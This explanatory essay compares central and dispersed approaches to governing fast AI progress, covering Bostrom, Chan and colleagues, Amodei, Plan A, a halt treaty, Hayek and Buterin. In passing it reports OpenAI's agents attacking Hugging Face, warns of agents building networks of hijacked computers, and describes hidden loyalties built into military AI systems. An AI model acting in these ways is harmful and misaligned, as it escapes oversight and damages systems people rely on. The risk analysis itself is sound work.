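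The final delay was also a choice. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which is a problem of pace, but dozens of European companies had asked for a postponement because they feared falling behind rivals. Rivalry can therefore weaken a law through lobbying, even if nobody breaks it.

The main step in the United States in 2026 was a voluntary White House accord, signed on 29 September by President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Because it covers several rivals, it could reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful alone. But no court can enforce it, so it is weaker than even compulsory reporting.

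Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither government promised to limit development. The arrangement is evidence that rivals can talk about a shared danger, but the argument from competition doesn't deny that. The talks might still lead to further agreements. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August, although they had already been negotiating a test ban for years.

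In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes much further. Common Dreams reports that it would ban the development of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI work until federal safety rules exist, and create a new Cabinet-level agency. Opponents of slowing down argue that China would develop such systems first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, replies that China faces the same danger and that giving up on international policy before trying it is "a loser attitude". In November, Sanders was still urging the incoming Democratic majority in Congress to pass such measures.

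No major government imposed a legal ban in 2026, so the year's events cannot settle whether rivals would defeat one. They do show that lawmaking has been slow and that companies will stop briefly on their own when something goes wrong. The belief that restraint is futile may be part of the problem, since a developer who expects everyone else to carry on has little reason to stop. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged the industry in November to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down.

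## The view that runaway progress calls for central oversight

Advocates of central oversight accept much of the case for despair, including that rivals race one another and that laws usually arrive late. But they regard both as faults in how the world is organized, and they want to correct them before a dangerous technology appears. Their proposals range from mandatory reporting to an authority that no state could defy. Nick Bostrom supplied much of the theory, beginning with the most extreme case.

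### The singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else.

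Any singleton can solve coordination problems that a world of independent states cannot. Bostrom's examples include arms races and the danger that one state or small group will gain a decisive technology and use it against everyone else. He left open whether intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but thought it more likely than not, partly because of the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organizations. The trend is weak evidence, since the number of sovereign states has risen considerably since 1945 as empires broke up.

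He didn't claim that a singleton would be good. The 2005 note gives reasons to want one and reasons to fear one, but it doesn't explain why technology might make one necessary. He took up that question in a later paper.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

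His main example is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, but he supposes that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade his colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, students would have started guessing why. No government could have collected all the glass, metal and batteries.

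The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years, or something equally bad. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

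1. States cannot monitor people closely enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

The remedy depends on where the danger comes from. If bombs were easy to make, the danger would come from a small number of people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use such a weapon and could not be deterred. That is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. To stop all of them, states would need what he calls preventive policing. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings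 and alerts an officer to anything suspicious.

Domestic surveillance would do little to prevent war if a new weapon gave an advantage to whichever state attacked first. For this case, Bostrom proposes stronger global governance, meaning institutions that could reliably make states cooperate. Some technologies would require both surveillance and global governance. If one person could make a virus that killed billions, for example, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

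Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might lead states into the second kind of trap. If an intelligence explosion requires huge data centres, only a few states and companies can start one, so his argument for global governance applies to AI much better than his argument for mass surveillance does. The surveillance argument would become more relevant if software became so efficient that a small group could start an intelligence explosion on ordinary computers.

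Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that if it is true, only much stronger policing and much stronger global governance would give the world a general ability to protect itself. In his view, the case for building them grows stronger roughly in proportion to the probability of the hypothesis. He says almost nothing about the dangers of either because he thinks people already know them well, and he doesn't decide whether the world should want them.

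Bostrom needs a general ability because nobody knows which technology is the black ball. If people could identify the dangerous technology in advance, they could regulate only that one. He does suggest starting with narrow measures of this kind, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply made-to-order DNA instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to a draft of the paper, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

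### Why the powers would have to come first

Bostrom thinks a government that waited until a particular danger was in sight would act too late. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear weapons could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. States need time to explain why they want an agreement, negotiate it and build institutions to carry it out. If someone published instructions for an easily made weapon, the world might have only days or hours to respond.

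Chan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to automated AI research in a September 2026 paper. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The Greek technology outlet Infocom reports that Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit their companies to anything.

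Proponents of central oversight argue that an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. Defences may also be slower than threats. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

The schedule could be tight, though the figures are rough. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at Chinese and Western institutions, says that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Chan and colleagues tentatively forecast a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half of research becoming fully automatic, so a developer that began preparing on the day that happened would finish after the speed-up.

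This argument makes mild oversight easier to justify in advance than strict oversight. Asking companies for reports does little harm if no intelligence explosion comes, but a government that builds an apparatus for stopping research will still have that power. The milder measures also have the widest support.

### Making companies report

Chan and colleagues' first priority is to let governments see how far companies have automated their research. Companies use new systems internally before they sell them, so most of this research could be automated without anyone outside noticing. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must measure.

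As a remedy, they suggest a standard set of reports to governments and outside auditors. Companies would disclose the breakdown of research spending that economists need to estimate whether an explosion is likely. They would also report the share of research that AI does and how quickly algorithms are improving, so that officials could recognize an explosion when it began. Other reports would cover incidents and how each company decides to expand its internal use of a system. These duties would fall mainly on the companies with the best systems for AI research.

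Outsiders could also test a system before its developer used it internally, or work permanently inside the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants.

Clymer and colleagues ask developers to tell their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research. They also propose a test for when automation has gone far enough to matter. By their definition, AI agents do most of a laboratory's research and engineering once losing the agents would reduce its productivity more than losing half of its engineers and researchers. This test is easier to picture than a benchmark score, but a company would have to estimate the result because it is unlikely to remove either group to find out.

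For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025, and asked what they thought of such measures. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, researchers raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected a public release.

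The researchers disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. Even supporters saw difficulties. A forecaster pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger it stands for. For example, a regulator can check a test score, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an intelligence explosion is happening. Another researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Timing was also a problem, because a line drawn too early would block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless.

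Yet a former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule has an advantage over a flexible one because companies have less room to dispute a numerical limit than an official's judgement.

The study's abstract says that almost all participants favoured transparency, while the body of the paper counts five who expressed a clear preference for it over fixed limits, often unprompted. Both can be true, since a person may want companies to report and also want red lines. The results aren't a representative poll of the profession, as the team invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through recommendations and professional contacts. The interviews are more useful for the objections they record, which anyone designing a stricter system has to answer.

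Reporting may leave a government well informed but without the power to act. Clymer and colleagues add that governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly when safety clearly requires it.

### Permission to continue

Under Chan and colleagues' second priority, governments would gain some of those powers. A government could let a company continue automated research only if the company monitored its systems adequately, or it could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Officials could prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre without shutting down the rest. They could also require companies to test the riskiest systems on isolated networks. Chan and colleagues are firm about their priorities, but they ask policymakers only to "consider" each of these measures.

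The limit on capabilities goes furthest, because it would limit the speed of progress. But regulators would need an agreed measure of capability to enforce it, and the same history can look steady on one scale and explosive on another.

They also want governments to influence what companies build, for instance by offering prizes, tax incentives or computing power for safety research. Their third priority, preparing society to adapt, includes emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control, and better medical defences against engineered diseases. It also includes the careful use of AI to help governments work faster, which directly addresses the pacing problem.

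Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also moved towards stronger control. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He wanted developers to submit leading models to testing and audits, as aircraft makers must with aeroplanes, and the authorities to block or reverse the release of models that failed. This amounts to national licensing of releases, but it leaves open how quickly a company may improve the models it doesn't release.

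Three months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He said he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he warned that within six to twelve months more capable agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used them well.

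Amodei's plan starts with companies rather than governments, and it does not call for a halt to training. Each leading company would give a permanent team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, examine models during training and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from their governments, since competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Until then, Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown would not let it overtake the United States.

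Anthropic adopted the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The evaluators would give outsiders a much better view than written reports do. But evaluators who only check and report cannot order a company to stop, so the first step falls in the mildest grade of oversight, even though it is unusually intrusive.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit agreed among the leading companies could protect both the public and the companies' lead, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which purpose had shaped its details.

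Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they are meant as a minimum. His main objection is to an assumption behind the whole approach, that competent management and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and anyone who rejects this assumption will want more than limits on the pace of development.

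### Agreements between rival states

A national licence binds only the companies that one country can regulate. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to share information about incidents, use war games to rehearse for an intelligence explosion, and fund research into ways of verifying an international agreement. Others have already designed such an agreement.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published the most detailed design, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The group was known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about an AI race that ends badly. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, calls a joint regulatory regime with China its linchpin.

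The two governments would regulate AI by regulating chips. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), they would track 98.5 per cent of the relevant chips and keep them at audited "whitesites". Neither would have to trust the other, but they would need one or two years to develop the technology to check each other's compliance. AI would advance rapidly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, developers would pause once AI systems were as able as human geniuses and work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They would deploy millions of these systems only after the pause.

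Progress under the plan would be slow only in comparison with an intelligence explosion. Only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's creators. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain in their summary of the interview that Kokotajlo presents the plan as a proposal, not a prediction.

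If algorithms became 67 times as efficient, the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips could do as much as the whole original stock did with the old software. Plan A is therefore also meant to slow algorithmic progress, which is much harder to police than hardware because people can keep ideas in their heads. The plan assumes that hiding enough computing power will become feasible after about ten years, so even a successful agreement would only provide more time.

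Plan A also differs from most forms of central oversight in that the two governments would centralize control over chips in order to spread power and the technology's benefits more widely. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* that the plan is meant to prevent both a loss of control and a monopoly on superintelligence by a small group of executives, officials or states. Research would become transparent, and many companies and countries would catch up with the leaders.

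Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop the race altogether. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods, however responsible, will lose control of it, and that it will kill everyone. They want an international authority to monitor anyone with a substantial number of advanced chips, and suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They accept that states might have to use force to uphold a ban. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in an air strike.

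Researchers at the same institute have turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked chips and checked what their owners used them for. The coalition would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems. Unlike Plan A, the treaty has no target date, and the halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely.

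The drafters acknowledge that under the treaty the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They also acknowledge that the treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present race does.

Both plans try to avoid von Neumann's objection that a ban needs an all-powerful enforcer. They would need an agreement between two rivals, with chips replacing uranium as the scarce and detectable ingredient. This is more realistic than founding a world government, but a country that never consented to the agreement and risked an air strike for defying it might see little difference between the two.

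### The authority as the danger

The proposals give very different powers to whoever is in charge.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Over what | How they would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | National governments | Reporting and the conditions for expanding automated research | Standard reports, outside auditors, oversight of data centres |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies, then democratic governments, then all major powers | Safety standards and the rate of progress | Evaluators inside the companies |
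| Plan A | The United States and China | Chips, and how far AI may advance before 2040 | Chip tracking and audited sites |
| Draft halt treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Chip tracking and checks on how owners use chips |
| Bostrom's general remedy | States with far greater police powers, and an institution that could overrule them | Any technology that could devastate civilization | Surveillance of individuals and inspection of states |

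An authority that can stop everyone else can also use that power for its own ends. Even the mild proposals carry this risk. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. The government could do this without breaking the law, by applying the safety conditions more strictly to some companies than to others.

The risk is greatest with a singleton, as Bostrom explained in 2005. When one state adopts a ruinous system, its rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and other countries can show them a better way to live. A bad singleton would have no rivals, and its people would have nowhere else to go. With good enough surveillance, it might also prevent opposition from forming, so the mistake could be permanent.

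The danger would remain even if the machinery were kept switched off until an emergency. Bostrom calls such a standby system "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could simply switch it on. He also notes that his hypothesis alone gives no reason to insist on a legitimate authority. One dominant superpower that could impose its will on everyone in an emergency would be enough to prevent devastation. The case for making the authority accountable therefore has to rest on other reasons.

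He offers several replies to the objection. Engineers might design a surveillance system that worked only when several independent bodies gave permission, and that showed officials only the information they needed. He admits that nobody knows how likely this is to work. He also suggests that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent people from building a worse one in a panic. Governments do legislate hastily after disasters. The United States Congress, for example, passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001. But a government that already has a surveillance system can also expand it in a panic.

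For AI, the most important reply is that power may become concentrated anyway. Chan and colleagues argue that checks and balances work only while no one can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. An intelligence explosion could give one company or state that advantage. The choice would then be between an authority designed in advance, with some limits on its power, and a winner that had accepted no limits. The halt treaty's drafters make a similar argument when they compare its authoritarian risks with those of the race.

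The case for central oversight is only as strong as the evidence that progress will run away. If AI advances gradually and rivals stay close behind one another, competition will keep limiting what any of them can do, and a powerful central authority would be the main threat to that balance. How much power the argument justifies also depends on the threat. It could support an agency that pauses a training run without supporting one that watches every citizen.

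Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to bind themselves as well as the companies. They suggest requiring government AI systems to obey the law, publishing information about how those systems are supposed to behave, and buying AI tools that help the branches of government check one another. Citizens and independent organizations would also need timely access to capable AI to detect and challenge abuses. Both the safeguards and the powers they are supposed to restrain take years to build, and a government in a hurry has much more reason to finish the powers first.

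## The view that an unpredictable future calls for dispersed control

Advocates of dispersed control doubt that safeguards would hold once one authority had power over every developer, so they would rather leave decisions to many decision-makers. Some think a central authority would know too little to decide well, and others think people find out what a technology does only by using it. Some fear that whoever ran the authority would seize power. Others believe better defences could replace much of the control regulators want. They disagree about how much law is necessary, and several of them don't expect a Singularity at all.

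### Hayek on what planners cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked who should decide how an economy uses its resources. He was answering Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who had defended a form of socialism with a central planning board. Hayek argued that no one person ever knows all of an economy's resources and techniques and everybody's wishes. If someone did, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. Instead, millions of people each know a little of this information, and what they know is often contradictory.

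Hayek conceded that a panel of experts might be best placed to master scientific knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose the right experts. But an economy also depends on knowledge of particular places and moments. A foreman knows that a machine is idle, and a shipper knows which vessel is about to leave half empty. Hayek argued that such facts can't reach a central office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

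Prices let people coordinate without collecting the facts in one place. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, so manufacturers use less of it and the makers of substitutes produce more. Manufacturers don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal, and tens of thousands of people adjust without receiving an order.

Hayek also argued that economic problems arise only because things change. If everything went as expected, planners could draw up one plan and keep to it. Faster change makes planning harder, because facts go out of date while officials collect them. Suppose each fact has a 2 per cent chance of changing in any week and takes ten weeks to reach the planners. About 18 per cent of the facts will be out of date when they arrive. If the chance rises to 10 per cent a week, the share rises to about 65 per cent.

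An AI regulator would have a similar problem. The first person to notice that a new system behaves strangely may be an engineer in the laboratory or a nurse in a hospital that uses it. By the time a quarterly report reaches the ministry, the company may have replaced the system. Hayek's remedy was to leave decisions to the person on the spot, who would still need some outside information. Prices supply that information for a commodity like tin, but developers have no price that reflects how much harm a system may do to strangers. A company that keeps the profits while others bear the losses can make a bad decision even with excellent local knowledge.

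Hayek's reasoning is a strong objection to an authority that tries to direct research in detail, but a much weaker one to an authority that forbids a few clearly dangerous activities. Forbidding them mostly takes scientific knowledge, the kind he thought experts might be able to master.

### Whether AI could gather the facts

AI could shorten the delay. If facts change at the faster rate but reach the planners in two weeks instead of ten, only 19 per cent are out of date. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell later defended central planning in a paper replying directly to Hayek.

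Hayek's main objection to central planning, however, concerned the data rather than the calculation. AI can process recorded information, such as invoices, sensor readings and incident reports, far faster than officials can. It is less useful for facts that nobody has written down or that people have a reason to hide, such as a weakness in a product they are about to sell. Companies will use AI too, so regulators will have to keep track of more decisions, made more quickly. AI therefore helps planners only if their tools improve faster than the activity they monitor grows. Keeping up would also require very detailed surveillance of everyone else.

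### Learning by trying

Even with perfect information about the present, a regulator would not know what an untried technology will do. The philosopher Max More, whose Extropy Institute promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, built the "proactionary principle" around this difficulty. He based the first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* on a 2004 summit at which Kurzweil was a keynote participant, and a revised version followed in 2005.

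Max More wrote the proactionary principle as an alternative to the precautionary principle. Under the 1999 version of the precautionary principle that More criticized, people should take precautions against a threatened harm even before scientists have established cause and effect, and the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the activity. More shifts this burden to whoever proposes a restriction. They would have to show that the harm is severe and reasonably likely, count the benefits people would lose, keep the restriction in proportion to the danger, and arrange for a later review of the decision.

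More's central reason is that people learn by acting as well as by looking ahead. He lists X-rays among the inventions that strict precaution would have blocked. Learning by acting can harm people, however. Many early X-ray workers suffered burns and cancers, and doctors learned from those injuries to limit the dose. In The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly adds that standing still while everything else changes quickly has downsides that may become visible only later.

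The American policy analyst Adam Thierer turned the same idea into a programme for governments. His book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues that people should be free by default to try out new technologies and business models, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. He thinks policies designed around worst-case scenarios also prevent best-case ones. Thierer draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that a society that forbids trials until they are proven safe becomes less safe, because it loses the knowledge the trials would have produced.

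Thierer's main evidence is the internet. In the 1990s, American companies could launch online services without a licence, and they came to dominate the industry. They also had a huge home market and plenty of investors, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from the lack of regulation. In place of licences, Thierer relies on education, competition, industry standards and lawsuits. But Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which he praises, weakened the last of these remedies by protecting websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

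People learn from experiments with the least harm when each trial is small, its faults show up soon, and the damage can be undone. Collingridge recommended technologies that allow such trials. A company can run one by giving a new AI system to a few hospitals. If it instead gives the system to a hundred million people in a week, any hidden fault affects all of them before anyone has learned from it. Faster progress gives people more to learn, but companies are also more tempted to skip the small trials.

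### How automation could make coups easier

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, yet officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and all of these people can refuse.

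Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler needs far fewer people to cooperate. Suppose a plot fails if anyone refuses to take part, and each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is about 37 per cent if the plot needs 100 people and about 90 per cent if it needs 10.

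| People whose cooperation the plot needs | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% |

Real plots can survive some refusals, and soldiers watch what their comrades do before deciding. But the calculation shows why automation could matter even if it made nobody more ruthless.

Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways in which a small group could exploit this. A head of government could have military systems built to obey him or her personally. A company's leaders could hide a loyalty to themselves in the systems they sell to the army, and those systems might pass it on to the successors they help design. A few people could also keep the best systems for hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves. An intelligence explosion would make these schemes much more dangerous by widening the leader's advantage.

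A single national AI project would put most of these opportunities in the same hands. The three researchers therefore advise governments to set one up only if other risks make it necessary, and then to protect it against coups. They want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and they want no individual to command enough military systems to take over the state. Auditors would search for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies would have access to the most capable systems.

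They would also have developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, which would restore some of the protection that human refusals now provide. Such training would be easiest to apply to an obvious crime, such as an order to arrest the legislature. It would be much harder to apply in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts each claim to be acting lawfully.

Their analysis gives little support to people who want governments to leave AI companies alone. Even with no central regulator, a company could secretly build loyal systems, and this would be easier if nobody inspected its work. Dispersed control in this sense therefore needs rules to maintain it.

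### Technologies that defend without a controller

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote the essay "My techno-optimism" in response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, Buterin accepts that AI may be an exception to the rule that technology is usually good, but he wants people to build protective technologies instead of handing governments control of AI.

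Buterin calls this programme "d/acc", short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up technologies that protect people better than they help attackers more than other technologies. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that free societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest takes power, or to accept a protector who never gives up power. If technology makes defence easier, people have less need of such a protector.

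Buterin's most detailed proposals are about disease. He wants cleaner indoor air, monitoring of wastewater for new viruses, cheap air testers, and vaccines whose designs anyone can use. Together, such measures can stop an outbreak even if none of them would be enough alone. If each infected person would normally infect three others, but air filtering halves transmission and masks and isolation cut the rest by 40 per cent, each case leads to only 0.9 new ones and the outbreak shrinks. The measures work even if nobody finds out who released the virus. They would not stop a virus as contagious as measles, because a case that would otherwise infect 12 people would still infect 3.6.

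He favours countering hacking with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Against misinformation, he points to Community Notes, which the social network X uses to add context to posts. X displays a note only if users who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful, so no official has to decide what is true.

Buterin adds that the danger often comes from the centre. He gives the example of Covid-19, saying that research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, a claim scientists still dispute, and that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus spreads through the air. An independent engineer who disagreed with the organization could still install an air filter without waiting for its permission.

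Someone has to pay for defences that protect everybody but earn little profit. Buterin helped develop "quadratic funding", in which a shared fund tops up private donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, whereas a single gift of $100 brings in only $100. The method therefore favours projects with many donors over those with a few rich ones. Buterin admits that it easily becomes a popularity contest, and that software running in the background gets very little. Wider use would also require somebody, most obviously a government, to fill the shared fund.

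### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor favor similar policies, although they expect AI to spread slowly and don't think an intelligence explosion will change that. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, which means preparing so that accidents and attacks do less damage and people recover sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor would place many defences outside the AI model. For example, a request that a model write a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal a password. A filter in the recipient's email program can check who sent the message and where its links lead, so it is better placed to stop the fraud. They also want to help defenders adopt AI, so that software companies find flaws in their programs before attackers do.

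Supporters of dispersed control oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies. Such restrictions become harder to enforce as knowledge spreads and costs fall, and they create new weaknesses in the meantime. If every bank and hospital depends on the same two or three models, one flaw can affect all of them at once. A variety of models would limit the damage. This is a good argument against uniformity, but having more companies doesn't guarantee variety. Ten companies that train similar models on much the same data may all overlook the same flaw.

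Because experts disagree so deeply about the future of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help no matter which experts turn out to be right. For example, securing the electricity grid against hackers is worth doing even if AI never gets much better. But such policies may fall far short of what an intelligence explosion would require.

### How much law they would accept

None of these writers wants to abolish law. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours as compatible with a competitive economy. The others differ widely in how much regulation they would accept, and those who expect runaway progress aren't consistently more or less willing to regulate.

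| Advocate | Law they accept | View of runaway progress |
|---|---|---|
| More | Liability for foreseeable injuries, and restrictions on activities whose harm is likely and severe | Doubts that there will be a sudden break |
| Thierer | Lawsuits and consumer protection, with advance limits only in extreme cases | Argues from ordinary innovation |
| Davidson and colleagues | Compulsory audits and disclosure, and strict limits on how governments use AI | Take an intelligence explosion seriously |
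| Buterin | Liability and, if that is not enough, a means of pausing AI worldwide | Thinks superintelligence could take five years or fifty |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transparency rules, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers | Expect gradual change |

In 2025 More, in *Extropic Thoughts*, began a series on the subject with posts titled "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity".

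Several of them rely on liability because it is flexible. A court can award damages for a harm that no legislator foresaw. Buterin contrasts this with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. He didn't share the common fear that the bill would threaten open-source software, but he thought it was fitted too closely to the technology of the day. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for a reported $6 million, far below the bill's threshold.

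Buterin would start by making users liable, since they decide what to do with an AI system. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also accept extending liability to the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. His most unusual proposal is to make the owners of equipment pay if an AI system hijacks it and uses it to cause a disaster. This would give every hospital, bank and laboratory a reason to improve its security, though it would also punish some victims of hacking.

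Liability is a weaker check on developers if the future is unpredictable. More praises the common law for holding people responsible for harm in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. Under that rule, a developer would owe least for harm that was hard to foresee, which is the kind that worries people most. Legislators could instead impose strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful. But no form of liability works if the damage far exceeds the company's wealth, or if no court survives to hear the case. Buterin also notes that liability would do little to restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

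### When one failure is enough

Dispersal protects people if the survivors of a mistake can learn from it and carry on. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing a disastrous system. The chance that all ten do so is about one in ten trillion, but the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. If a single release could kill everyone, ten independent laboratories are much more dangerous than one equally careful laboratory.

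Bostrom's example of an easily made bomb has this structure, and Michael Nielsen, a scientist who used to work on AI, develops the same worry in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He asks whether people will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks the discovery of such recipes is likely eventually, and that superintelligent machines would make it happen sooner. An obedient machine would not remove the danger, because it could obey a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to obtain weapons capable of killing nearly everyone.

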